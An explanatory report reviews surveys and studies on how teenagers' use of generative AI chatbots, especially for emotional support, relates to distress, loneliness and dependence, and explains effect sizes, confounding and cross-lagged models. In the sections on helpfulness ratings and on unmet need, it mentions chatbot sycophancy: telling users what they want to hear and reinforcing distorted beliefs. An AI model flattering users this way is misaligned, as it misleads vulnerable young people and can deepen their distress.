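# How generative AI use affects teenagers' psychological well-being: the evidence beyond school results

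## Well-being outcomes, study designs and how much teenagers use chatbots

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Teenagers know it mainly through chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in autumn 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots and that about three in ten did so every day. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reported survey data showing that nearly three-quarters of American children have used a chatbot by the age of 13.

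Much of the public debate about teenagers and generative AI is about school, including cheating, grades and whether students still learn to write essays. A smaller and newer body of research covers how generative AI affects teenagers' psychological well-being. Researchers in this area study different products, measure different outcomes and often recruit adults, so their results are easy to misread if you don't know some of the terms.

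### Kinds of chatbot and kinds of outcome

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are built for many tasks. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are designed or mostly used for friendship, romance or role-play. Well-being chatbots are designed to teach coping skills or improve mood, and are usually overseen by clinicians or educators. Teenagers' conversations do not always fit these categories. For example, a teenager who opens ChatGPT for chemistry homework may stay to talk about a breakup. Talking about the breakup counts as emotional use, which means turning to a chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships.

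How to interpret a result still depends heavily on which product was studied. In their literature review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) stress that consumer chatbots differ substantially from therapeutic tools, which clinicians typically help design and control. A good result for a supervised well-being chatbot is therefore weak evidence about Character.AI, and harm found on Character.AI is weak evidence about supervised chatbots.

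Five outcomes recur in the research:

- Mood is how a person feels over days or weeks. In practice researchers mostly measure symptoms of depression and anxiety, for example with the 25-item Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale.
- Loneliness is the feeling of having less company or closeness than one wants. Some surveys use a single question about how frequently a student feels lonely, with "often" among the possible answers.
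- Agency is the sense that one can set goals, make decisions and act on them.
- Resilience is the ability to cope with and recover from stress or setbacks.
- Future orientation is how far a person thinks about, plans for and feels hopeful about their own future. A Pew question about the impact of AI "on you, personally over the next 20 years" comes close, though it measures an opinion of AI more than hope (36% of teenagers expected a positive impact and 15% a negative one).

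Mood and loneliness have established questionnaires and plenty of data, but none of the usage studies below reports a score for agency or resilience.

### What each study design can show

In a cross-sectional study, researchers measure everyone once. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) did this with students at English secondary schools and colleges in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. Students who often felt lonely had 1.58 times the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health support, after adjustment for nine other characteristics. Loneliness may lead students to use chatbots, talking to chatbots may crowd out friends and make students lonelier, or a third factor, such as a move to a new school, may lead to both. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from one round of measurement, and statistical adjustment only deals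 with the third factors they measured. Nagata and colleagues describe the evidence on teenagers as predominantly cross-sectional, so this limit applies to most of it.

A longitudinal study measures the same people two or more times. If loneliness in March predicts heavier chatbot use in September, but use in March does not predict loneliness in September, this suggests that loneliness comes before heavier use rather than after it. It doesn't prove that loneliness causes the use, because an unmeasured factor could affect loneliness first and chatbot use later.

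Schools that try out a new tool often run an uncontrolled before-and-after study, in which students fill in the same questionnaire before and after using the tool for some weeks. But moods also change for other reasons, such as exams ending or the weather improving. People who join a program when they feel unusually bad also tend to feel better later whatever they do, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate these changes from the effect of the chatbot.

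Randomized trials solve that problem. Researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot or a comparison condition, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is evidence of an effect. But the result applies only to the chatbot, volunteers and comparison tested, over the few weeks the trial lasted. A chatbot can outperform a waiting list much more easily than a conversation with a school counsellor. And no ethics board would let researchers assign 14-year-olds to months of intense attachment to a companion chatbot, so trials are better at detecting modest benefits than severe harms.

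### Reading an effect size

Questionnaires use different scales, and a gain of 2 points means nothing until one knows how widely people's scores spread. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the typical distance between one person's score and the average:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Suppose 100 teenagers use a well-being chatbot for a month and 100 do not. Afterwards, the first group averages 52 on a mood scale and the second averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The standardized effect size is (52 − 50) / 10 = 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means the average chatbot user scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect.

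Larger studies give more precise estimates. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an estimated effect of 0.2 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the chatbot might have no effect. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 0.1 to 0.3, so the effect is statistically significant but still small.

Surveys that count people, such as those who report serious distress, need a different measure. If 30% of chatbot users and 20% of non-users are distressed, the prevalence ratio is 30 / 20 = 1.5. Many papers instead report an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of distressed to undistressed people in each group. Here it is (30/70) / (20/80), or about 1.7. The two measures are close when the condition is rare but differ more when it is common. In this example, an odds ratio of 1.7 means that users are 50% more likely to be distressed, not 70%.

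### Minutes of use, from phone records

People are poor at remembering how long they spend on their phones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on memory by using data from Aura, a monitoring app that parents buy and install on a child's devices. The data covered 6,488 US children and teenagers aged 4 to 17, from September 2024 to April 2025. Aura's on-screen keyboard registers typing inside each app, and for ChatGPT the researchers added network traffic.

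About a third of the sample (2,072, or 31.9%) used a generative AI app at least once in those seven months. The share was 42.0% at ages 13 to 14 and 50.4% at 15 to 17. Nagata and colleagues write that about a third of 4- to 17-year-olds report *daily* use, which looks like a misreading of this finding.

Most of these users barely used the apps. The median was 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds, while the mean was 2.37 minutes, thirteen times as much. A few heavy users can produce a gap this large. For example, if five users averaged 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 11 minutes a day, the median would be 0.2 minutes and the mean 2.37, with the fifth user accounting for nearly all of the total.

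The real data have the same shape. Three-quarters of users averaged 0.84 minutes a day or less, so the mean of 2.37 minutes is well above typical use. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, more than the lighter half of users combined. The published quartiles imply that this half, more than a thousand young people, typed for a total of less than 120 minutes a day. The youngest children do not account for this pattern, because the mean was also far above the median at ages 13 to 14 (2.45 minutes against 0.17) and at ages 15 to 17 (2.33 against 0.28).

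Maheux and colleagues put the heaviest users at over 40 minutes a day. That threshold is three standard deviations above the mean on weekend days, and the equivalent across all days is about 34 minutes. Neither figure measures how many teenagers exceed it.

Because of this skew, a study that compares all users with all non-users will mostly compare people who type for a few seconds a day with people who don't use chatbots at all. If long daily conversations harm some teenagers, such a study could easily miss the harm.

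The records also leave out a lot:

- They exclude chatbots opened in a web browser, which is how many students work on a laptop, and anything a child says aloud to a chatbot.
- They cover only devices on which a parent installed Aura. A school computer or a friend's phone would not count.
- The researchers looked only at apps whose main purpose is generative AI, and they dropped new or little-used ones with under 1,000 reviews. My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, falls outside that definition.
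- Typing is only part of a conversation, and the keyboard data probably capture little of the time a teenager spends reading replies.

Maheux and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for several of these reasons. Families who pay for monitoring software may also be stricter than most. Five of the eight authors worked for Aura, although the findings do little to promote its product. The gaps help explain why the median was only 11 seconds when Pew found that three in ten teenagers used chatbots daily. Pew asked about chatbots on any device, at least six months later, and one quick question a day counts as daily use.

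The records don't show what the young people typed, though the list of apps gives some indication. ChatGPT reached 79% of users, but of the 17 apps with ten or more users, developers marketed seven for companionship. PolyBuzz had 172 users and Character AI had 128.

### How many teenagers turn to chatbots with their feelings

Researchers have to ask people whether they use chatbots for emotional support, and the results vary widely. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that a review by Bodner, Lim and colleagues found published estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users. Headlines can add to the confusion. The summary of Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, says four out of five US teenagers use chatbots "for schoolwork and emotional support", which combines a very common use with a much less common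 one.

Four careful surveys give a better picture. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same autumn 2025 survey as Faverio and Sidoti. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, and their partners ran two national surveys of young people. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. The English school study by Okechukwu and colleagues is the largest of the four.

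| Survey | Who | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Ever used a chatbot to get emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues (RAND, first survey) | 1,058 US youths, 12–21 | Feb–March 2025 | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues (RAND, second survey) | 1,009 US youths, 12–21 | Nov 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
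| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mainly 11–18 | Feb–May 2025 | Used an AI platform for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |

Age accounts for part of the spread. Both RAND samples include young adults, who use chatbots this way more than teenagers do, and 24.1% of the 18- to 21-year-olds in the November survey had done so. Excluding them, using the population weights published in the papers, leaves a figure of roughly 16% for those aged 12 to 17. That is much closer to Pew's 12%, and with samples of this size the difference may be due to chance. Other surveys of older groups also show higher use. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that one in five US adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots. In the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), one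 in four of the 2,020 students had used generative AI for mental health support within six months.

The first RAND survey ran in February and March 2025, not in 2024 as the second RAND paper says, so the rise from 13.1% to 19.2% took about nine months. By the same weighted calculation, the share among 12- to 17-year-olds rose from about 8% to 16%, while the share among 18- to 21-year-olds rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%. The younger group therefore seems to account for most of the growth. This calculation is rough because the first survey had only 147 respondents aged 18 to 21. The second survey also added the word "stressed", which could have raised the figure by itself.

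The share of all young people who sought such advice at least monthly barely changed between the two surveys, from 8.6% to 8.2%. Among users, the share fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, because the growth in users came from people who sought advice less than once a month.

Neither age nor date can explain the English 2.7%. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, and the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* puts the share who had turned to chatbots for mental health support at one in four. That is about nine times as many in much the same country. (An Ontario school survey found 21% for emotional use.)

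Okechukwu and colleagues point to how they framed the question. Many surveys ask what people do with AI and list emotional support as one of the uses. The English students instead saw a list of sources of mental health support, from websites to specialist clinics, that included "AI/LLM platforms" (an LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots). A girl who asked ChatGPT how to answer a hurtful message might say yes to a question about getting "advice" when "sad, angry or nervous" but not count it as mental health support. The AI platforms named as examples were ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, so students who confide in a Character.AI persona may also have skipped that option. The question excluded use more than a year ago, but this can't matter very much for such a new technology, and the share of Bath students reached one in four with a shorter window.

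The English sample also has problems, because its schools came mainly through local authorities around Oxfordshire and Liverpool rather than by random selection, and a quarter of the students who agreed to take part stopped before they reached the question. It seems fairest to read 2.7% as the share who regarded a chatbot as a source of mental health support in early 2025, and 12% to 16% as the share of US teenagers who had ever brought a feeling or personal problem to a chatbot by late 2025.

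The surveys are more consistent about which teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional reasons. In England, the odds of use rose by 46% for each standard deviation increase in depression and anxiety symptoms, and were also higher among students who had self-harmed, often went hungry or belonged to an ethnic minority. In the second RAND survey, use was more common among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health. Pew found emotional use among 21% of Black teenagers and 8% of White ones. In any study that simply compares emotional users with everyone else, the users were therefore probably worse off before they started using chatbots this way.

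### What "helpful" means

In the second RAND survey, 25.0% of those who used chatbots for advice called it very helpful, 66.7% somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful. Most users (63.3%) had told nobody that they used chatbots this way, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult. In the English study, 52 students had relied on AI alone. There, 92.1% of users had also sought help elsewhere, though the people who helped them may not have known about the chatbot.

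Ratings of "helpful" don't show whether users felt better than they would have without the advice, because nobody recorded their mood before and after or followed a similar group who went without it. McBain and colleagues add that high ratings may reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. For example, a teenager who has fallen out with a friend may well find it helpful to hear that the friend was entirely to blame.

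The ratings also depend on the answer options. RAND's respondents could choose "somewhat helpful", and two-thirds did. Okechukwu and colleagues offered "helpful", "unhelpful" and "neither", and 55.9% chose "helpful". Of the English students who had used a chatbot for support, 63.2% said they had wanted more support than they got.

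## The Ontario survey: emotional use of AI and distress in 39,761 students

Teenagers can find a chatbot's advice helpful and still be distressed, so researchers also need to measure the mental health of those who confide in chatbots. Bonnesen, Krygsman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Affective Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Youth Mental Health*, using survey answers from 39,761 students in Ontario, Canada. Students who had turned to a chatbot about their feelings were about twice as likely as other students to have serious emotional problems. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared students who were alike in other ways.

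### Who took part and what they answered

The students were in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18, in four of Ontario's school boards (the local bodies that run public schools). They filled in anonymous questionnaires at school between May 2025 and March 2026, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. Their average age was about 13, according to *When Kids Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, a post by the digital safety education company The White Hatter, so many were not yet teenagers. This probably matters little for the main result, because Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that the link between emotional use and distress did not differ significantly by school level.

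The researchers separated emotional use of AI from "functional" use, meaning use for schoolwork. A total of 8,408 students (21.1%) reported emotional use, a broad category that includes both a student who once asked how to apologise to a friend and one who confides in a chatbot every night.

Emotional use was more common among older students and racialized students. It also differed by gender. Medimap's *One in Five Students Is Asking a Chatbot for Emotional Advice* gives rates of 34.2% for gender-diverse students, 27.2% for girls and 14.2% for boys.

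The main outcome was emotional problems, meaning symptoms of anxiety and depression. Students answered seven questions from the Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales, which give a total score from 0 to 14. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a serious problem. That cut-off identifies young people with enough symptoms that they may need further assessment or support, according to *Hver femte unge bruger AI til at håndtere følelsesmæssige problemer* (2026), an interview with Bonnesen in the Danish newspaper B.T. Reaching it isn't a diagnosis. A maximum of 14 points across seven questions works out to two points per question, so a student who gave the middle answer every time would just reach the cut-off.

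Students also answered questions about loneliness and about mattering, the sense of being important to other people. Items from two established questionnaires illustrate such questions. The UCLA loneliness scale for children, used in the school trial *CACE closed*, includes "How often do you feel that you have no one to talk to?" The General Mattering Scale, used in *The Double Jeopardy of Feeling Lonely and Unimportant*, includes "How important do you feel you are to other people?" Feeling lonely and feeling unimportant overlap, but a teenager can have plenty of company and still suspect that nobody would notice if they stayed at home. In Ontario, emotional users felt lonelier and less important to others.

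### From 1.98 to 1.26

Among emotional users, 57.7% reached the cut-off for serious emotional problems. Among other students, 29.2% did. Multiplying these percentages by the size of each group gives approximate numbers of students:

| | Serious emotional problems | Below the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional users | 4,851 | 3,557 | 8,408 |
| Other students | 9,155 | 22,198 | 31,353 |
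| All students | 14,006 | 25,755 | 39,761 |

The unadjusted prevalence ratio is 57.7 / 29.2 = 1.98. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.91 to 2.04, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The odds ratio from the same figures is about 3.3, which sounds much worse but describes the same difference in prevalence.

The table also shows that about 35% of all the students reached this measure's cut-off for serious problems. About 35% of the students with serious problems had used a chatbot emotionally, compared with 14% of those below the cut-off. A school that checked only on students who used chatbots emotionally would miss nearly two-thirds of its distressed students, and 42% of the students it checked on would be below the cut-off.

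Bonnesen and colleagues then adjusted for demographics, loneliness, mattering and academic use of AI, in effect comparing emotional users with other students who resembled them on all of these. The prevalence ratio fell to 1.26, so emotional users were still 26% more likely to have serious problems than similar students who didn't use chatbots this way.

One way to see what the drop means is to ask how many emotional users would have serious problems if their rate were no higher than that of similar students. The answer is about 57.7 / 1.26 = 45.8%, which is already far above the 29.2% among students who didn't use chatbots emotionally. So of the 28.5 percentage points that separate the two groups, around 16.6 go with the measured differences between them, such as emotional users being lonelier. The other 11.9 points remain unexplained. (This is approximate, because 1.26 is an average and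 the real ratio varies between students.)

The ratio did vary by gender. Medical Dialogues reports a weaker link among gender-diverse students than among boys, but chatbots may not affect gender-diverse students any less. If half of a group has serious problems without emotional use, the ratio for that group can't exceed 2, whereas it can reach 5 for a group that starts at 20%.

### Confounders and mediators

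If loneliness and mattering were confounders, most of the crude link was spurious and 1.26 is the real effect, but that conclusion could be badly wrong if they were mediators.

A confounder affects both of the things being studied and so creates a link between them. A boy whose best friend moves away may become lonely, and loneliness may both make him depressed and lead him to talk to a chatbot. Depression and chatbot use then occur together even if the chatbot doesn't affect his mood. Adjusting for loneliness removes this misleading link.

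A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. Suppose instead that the boy starts spending his evenings with a chatbot, stops answering his friends' messages, and becomes lonely and then depressed. Loneliness is a mediator here because it is part of how the chatbot harmed him, so adjusting for it removes that part of the harm from the estimate.

The calculation is the same in both cases, so the data can't tell a researcher which one applies. An invented example with 100 emotional users and 100 other students makes this clearer. Suppose that 60% of lonely students and 20% of other students are distressed, whether or not they use chatbots emotionally:

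| | Lonely | Not lonely | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emotional users | 50, of whom 30 distressed | 50, of whom 10 distressed | 40 distressed |
| 100 other students | 25, of whom 15 distressed | 75, of whom 15 distressed | 30 distressed |

The crude ratio is 40 / 30 = 1.33. But the rate of distress among lonely students is the same in both rows, and so is the rate among students who aren't lonely, so the ratio adjusted for loneliness is 1.

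If the 50 lonely users were lonely before they first used a chatbot, the adjusted ratio is correct and the chatbots did no harm. But perhaps the users started out like the other students, with 25 in every 100 lonely, and chatbot use made another 25 lonely. Those 25 users' risk of distress would have risen from 20% to 60%, adding 10 distressed students. The chatbots would then have caused the entire difference between the groups, even though the adjusted ratio would still be 1.

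In the Ontario study, adjusting for demographics is fairly safe, since using a chatbot can't change a student's age or ethnicity. Whether to adjust for loneliness and mattering is harder to judge. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of university students in which loneliness mediated the relationship between depression and using chatbots for companionship. This suggests that depressed students feel isolated and then look for company from a chatbot. If that is what happens in Ontario, the researchers were right to adjust for loneliness. Mattering can also be an intermediate step. *(Anti)-mattering and its association with child maltreatment and loneliness*, a survey of 284 German speakers, found that a low sense of mattering partly accounted for the link between childhood maltreatment and loneliness.

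Loneliness and low mattering may also be results of emotional problems, the study's outcome, because depression makes people withdraw and feel worthless. If so, adjusting for them partly adjusts for depression itself, which would tend to push the ratio towards 1.

The ratio of 1.26 only compares serious problems in emotional users with those in students who are equally lonely and feel equally important to others. Estimating the total effect of emotional use would require adjusting only for things that came before it. The ratio would then probably fall between 1.26 and 1.98, and it would still be too high if the analysis left out important confounders such as bullying or a history of depression.

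### How much distress could emotional use cause?

Suppose for the sake of argument that the adjusted link is wholly causal. The share of serious problems among emotional users that would then be attributable to their chatbot use is:

$$\frac{PR - 1}{PR} = \frac{0.26}{1.26} \approx 0.21$$

PR is the prevalence ratio. Even on this assumption, 100 of every 126 emotional users with serious problems, or about 79%, would have had them anyway.

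Applied to the survey, 21% of 4,851 is about 1,000 students. That would be only roughly 7% of all the students with serious problems, because most distressed students hadn't used chatbots emotionally. If the whole crude link were causal, with no confounding and with loneliness and mattering acting only as mediators, the share among emotional users would be about 49%, or some 2,400 students. That is very hard to believe, since it requires that unhappy students were no more likely than happy ones to seek support from a chatbot.

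The true share could also be well below 21%. Distress itself may lead students to chatbots, in which case part of the adjusted link reflects the effect of distress on chatbot use. The survey can't even rule out that chatbots help emotional users slightly.

This calculation counts only students whom chatbot use pushed over the cut-off. A girl who already scored 10 and rose to 13 after months of bad advice would not add to the total. A yes-or-no measure of distress also reveals little about rare and extreme harm, which could be very serious for a few students while barely moving an average across 8,408.

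### Does purpose matter more than amount?

The Ontario results suggest that it matters what students use AI for. Schoolwork use, reported by 43.2% of students according to B.T., was more common than emotional use but less strongly linked to emotional problems. The White Hatter concludes that parents learn little by asking whether a child uses AI and more by asking what the child uses it for.

Still, Medical Dialogues describes a moderate dose-response relationship for schoolwork, meaning that emotional problems were more common the more students used AI for school. One plausible reason is that students who struggle need more help. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who had more difficulty with planning and with controlling their emotions were more likely to use generative AI and found it more useful for schoolwork.

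Other surveys mostly show the same pattern, though few compare the purpose of AI use with the amount. The closest American counterpart is a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group. Chatterjee reports that 90% had used a chatbot. Those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

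Nearly two-thirds of the JED students used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That is about three times the Ontario figure for emotional use, and the surveys' different wording probably explains much of the gap. Chatterjee interviewed a 17-year-old who asks a chatbot to prioritise her tasks when she has too many. She would fit the JED description, but she might not tell the Ontario researchers that she had sought emotional help. Questions about school can also be requests for reassurance. A 15-year-old who was scared of failing a chemistry test kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?"

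The October 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, an online safety advocacy group, tells us more about when use begins. Chatterjee reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Studies restricted to teenagers therefore miss the first years of use. This figure covers overall use, so it can't show whether the purpose of use matters.

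*GenAI in the Lives of Young Adults* (Maheux, Maes and Buck, 2026), published in the *Journal of Adolescent Health*, looked more closely at why young adults use generative AI. According to a summary by RESIC, a research centre at the Université libre de Bruxelles (*New article publication*, 2026), those who used it for learning and exploration had lower levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness, while those who used it for social and emotional support had higher levels of depression and anxiety.

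Among men, emotional use was also associated with greater loneliness. Among women, poorer mental health was associated with using AI for dating and sexuality, but also with the practical purpose of automating tasks, so the purposes don't divide simply into good and bad. Men, Black participants and those from wealthier backgrounds used generative AI more often and for more purposes, but race and socioeconomic status didn't significantly change the links with mental health. Since the participants were young adults, the gender differences in particular may not hold for 14-year-olds.

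Studies of Chinese university students suggest that both the purpose and the amount of chatbot use may matter. In one that Nagata and colleagues describe, depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. In another, students with more depressive symptoms used chatbots more often and depended on them more. Purpose and amount are hard to separate if people who want company also talk to chatbots for longer.

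Students' skill with AI may also matter. In *Generative artificial intelligence literacy profiles differ in academic self-efficacy and subjective well-being*, Lee (2026) analyzed 2024 survey responses from 3,959 South Korean middle and high school students who had tried generative AI. The students rated their own ability to check AI's answers, communicate with it, and use it creatively and ethically. A clustering algorithm sorted them into a group of 1,867 with higher ratings and a group of 2,092 with lower ones. After adjustment for gender, school level, grades and family finances, well-being averaged 3.82 out of 5 in the group with higher ratings and 3.37 in the group with lower ratings.

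The difference of 0.45 points is about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. The six well-being questions covered hope for the future and meaning in life as well as happiness and friendships, so the result is also relevant to future orientation. But the students judged their own skills, and a confident teenager may give high ratings to both their AI skills and their life. Academic self-efficacy, or confidence in one's schoolwork, differed even more between the groups, by 0.69 points, which fits this explanation. Because Lee compared levels of skill, the result provides little evidence about whether emotional use is worse than use for homework, or whether longer use is worse than shorter use.

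The agreement between these surveys is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks. If unhappy young people everywhere look for comfort and contented ones have more energy for learning, the surveys would all find the same pattern even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Taking the link between emotional use and depression as proof of harm would also mean accepting that learning with ChatGPT treats depression.

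### Unmet need or added distress

Bonnesen and colleagues interpret emotional use as a possible sign of distress. Bonnesen told the University of Ottawa that it may indicate that a student lacks human company and help, and that the results don't mean AI is causing the students' struggles. Her co-author Tracy Vaillancourt suggests that adults treat emotional use as an opportunity for an open, nonjudgmental conversation. Medimap reports that Vaillancourt also sees some value in the chatbots, because some children feel isolated and have nobody else to turn to.

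The White Hatter offers a good analogy. People in hospital waiting rooms are sicker than people in coffee shops, but nobody concludes that waiting rooms make people ill. The analogy is imperfect, because people who are already sick can catch infections in waiting rooms and get sicker.

Anne Maheux, who led the young-adult study, told Chatterjee that preliminary data suggest the link between AI use and poor mental health may go both ways: young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and using it may then make their problems worse. Nagata and colleagues describe how this could happen. A chatbot is always available and carries none of the social risks of talking to a person, so a lonely teenager may practise less with real people and become lonelier. Sycophantic replies may also reinforce a distorted belief that a friend might have questioned, such as that everyone at school hates them.

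Bonnesen also takes this risk seriously. She told B.T. that chatbots are very good at imitating empathy and telling users what they want to hear, and that many platforms still have inadequate safeguards. The authors' reading and the rival one can therefore both be true, and the disagreement is mostly about how much each contributes.

On present evidence, unmet need probably explains more of the gap. Loneliness and feeling unimportant to others have many causes that predate chatbots, and one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that distress predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later distress. However, dependence is much narrower than emotional use, and the Ontario students answered only once. Their answers are equally consistent with chatbots making a minority of distressed students worse and with chatbots having no effect.

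## Which comes first, distress or dependence: a two-wave study of Chinese adolescents

Researchers have to question the same teenagers more than once to learn whether distress comes before or after AI use. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, aged 13.2 on average, in two waves about half a year apart. Students who were more anxious or depressed in the first wave tended to be more dependent on AI in the second, but earlier dependence did not measurably predict later anxiety or depression.

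AI dependence here means use that feels hard to control, causes problems and leads to distress when it stops. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, and it is not a recognised diagnosis.

### Compensation and displacement

According to the compensation account, distressed teenagers turn to AI because it gives them something they lack. A girl with nobody to sit with at lunch may find that a chatbot is always free to talk. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a 2026 interview study of adolescents, traces this idea to the older compensatory internet use model, which attributes excessive use to unmet needs rather than to an addictive technology.

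According to the displacement account, AI use comes first and leads to loneliness and distress. Time with a chatbot replaces time with friends, and a teenager who takes every quarrel to a chatbot gets less practice at settling quarrels with people.

Both accounts can be true at once, but compensation predicts that distress comes before AI dependence, while displacement predicts the reverse.

Huang and colleagues expected to find only compensation. They argued that relying on AI is unlikely to create new emotional problems because AI gives warmer and steadier replies than people get on social media. They therefore predicted that dependence would have no effect on later distress, and a weak test can easily seem to confirm a prediction of no effect.

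### What counted as AI in 2022

The students filled in paper questionnaires in class in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. Nearly all lived in central or southwestern China, and two-thirds came from families earning under 100,000 yuan a year (roughly $15,000). The first wave had 5,057 students, and about a quarter of them were missing from the second. Those who left differed slightly from those who stayed, for example by 0.12 standard deviations in depression.

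According to the paper, students read a definition of AI before they answered. It listed voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaomi's Xiaoai, the smart speaker Tmall Genie, service robots, and chatbots "such as ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot". This can't be right for the stated dates, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and Baidu launched ERNIE Bot in March 2023. Either the dates are wrong or students saw a different definition from the published one.

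Whether distress or dependence came first may not matter much for this report, because few of these students can have had much experience of modern chatbots. The journal received the manuscript in September 2023, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. When the students rated their dependence on "AI", most were probably thinking of a voice assistant or a smart speaker, and some may have had a phone in mind.

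### How common dependence was

Huang and colleagues adapted five statements from smartphone addiction questionnaires, including "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". Students rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and those who averaged more than 2 counted as dependent. By this standard, 17.1% were dependent in spring and 24.2% in autumn.

The cut-off is low enough that a student who mildly disagreed with four statements (a 2 each) and mildly agreed with one (a 3) would count as dependent, with an average of 2.2. A student who mildly agreed with two statements but strongly disagreed with the other three would average 1.8 and not count. So the percentages partly reflect how strongly students disagree with the statements.

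The average AI dependence score rose from 1.52 to 1.70, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but stayed on the "disagree" side of the scale. Agreement rose for every statement, and the share reporting withdrawal symptoms, for example, went from 9.7% to 15.5%. Average anxiety and depression fell slightly over the same months.

### How a cross-lagged model works

Averages for the whole sample can't show whether the students who became more dependent were the distressed ones. For that, Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations that a computer fits together:

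$$\text{dependence}_2 = a \cdot \text{dependence}_1 + b \cdot \text{distress}_1 + \ldots$$

$$\text{distress}_2 = c \cdot \text{distress}_1 + d \cdot \text{dependence}_1 + \ldots$$

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the spring and autumn waves, and the dots for gender, age, family status and chance.

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how much students stay as they were. The model includes them because a student who is dependent in autumn was probably fairly dependent in spring too, and the researchers want to know what distress adds to that. The cross-lagged coefficient *b* in effect compares the autumn dependence of students who were equally dependent in spring but differed in distress. Compensation predicts that *b* is above zero, and displacement predicts that the other cross-lagged coefficient, *d*, is above zero.

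Huang and colleagues fitted the model once for depression and once for anxiety. They measured both with standard symptom questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7:

| Spring measure | Autumn measure | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | below 0.001 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | below 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 | 0.191 |

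The coefficients are in standard deviations. If two students were equally dependent in spring but one was a standard deviation more depressed, the more depressed student would score on average 0.104 standard deviations higher on dependence in autumn, or about 0.07 points on the scale from 1 to 4. Cross-lagged effects tend to be small because most people change little, and guidelines for them count 0.104 and 0.078 as medium (0.07 to 0.12).

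If the model is right, the study rules out a medium effect of dependence on depression, but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval for this path, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.01 to 0.045.

### Escape and company

Huang and colleagues also asked students why they used AI. Escape ("to escape from family, friends, or other problems") and company ("to avoid being alone") helped explain the link between distress and later dependence, but entertainment and looking things up did not. Students who were more depressed in spring were slightly less interested in using AI for fun or information in autumn.

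This fits compensation well, but the motives account for little of the link between depression and later dependence. Depression predicted a stronger escape motive (0.072), which in turn predicted dependence (0.115). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.008, about a twelfth of the 0.104 in the table. The social motive adds about 0.005. Either other factors explain most of the link, or the three statements used to measure each motive did not capture it well.

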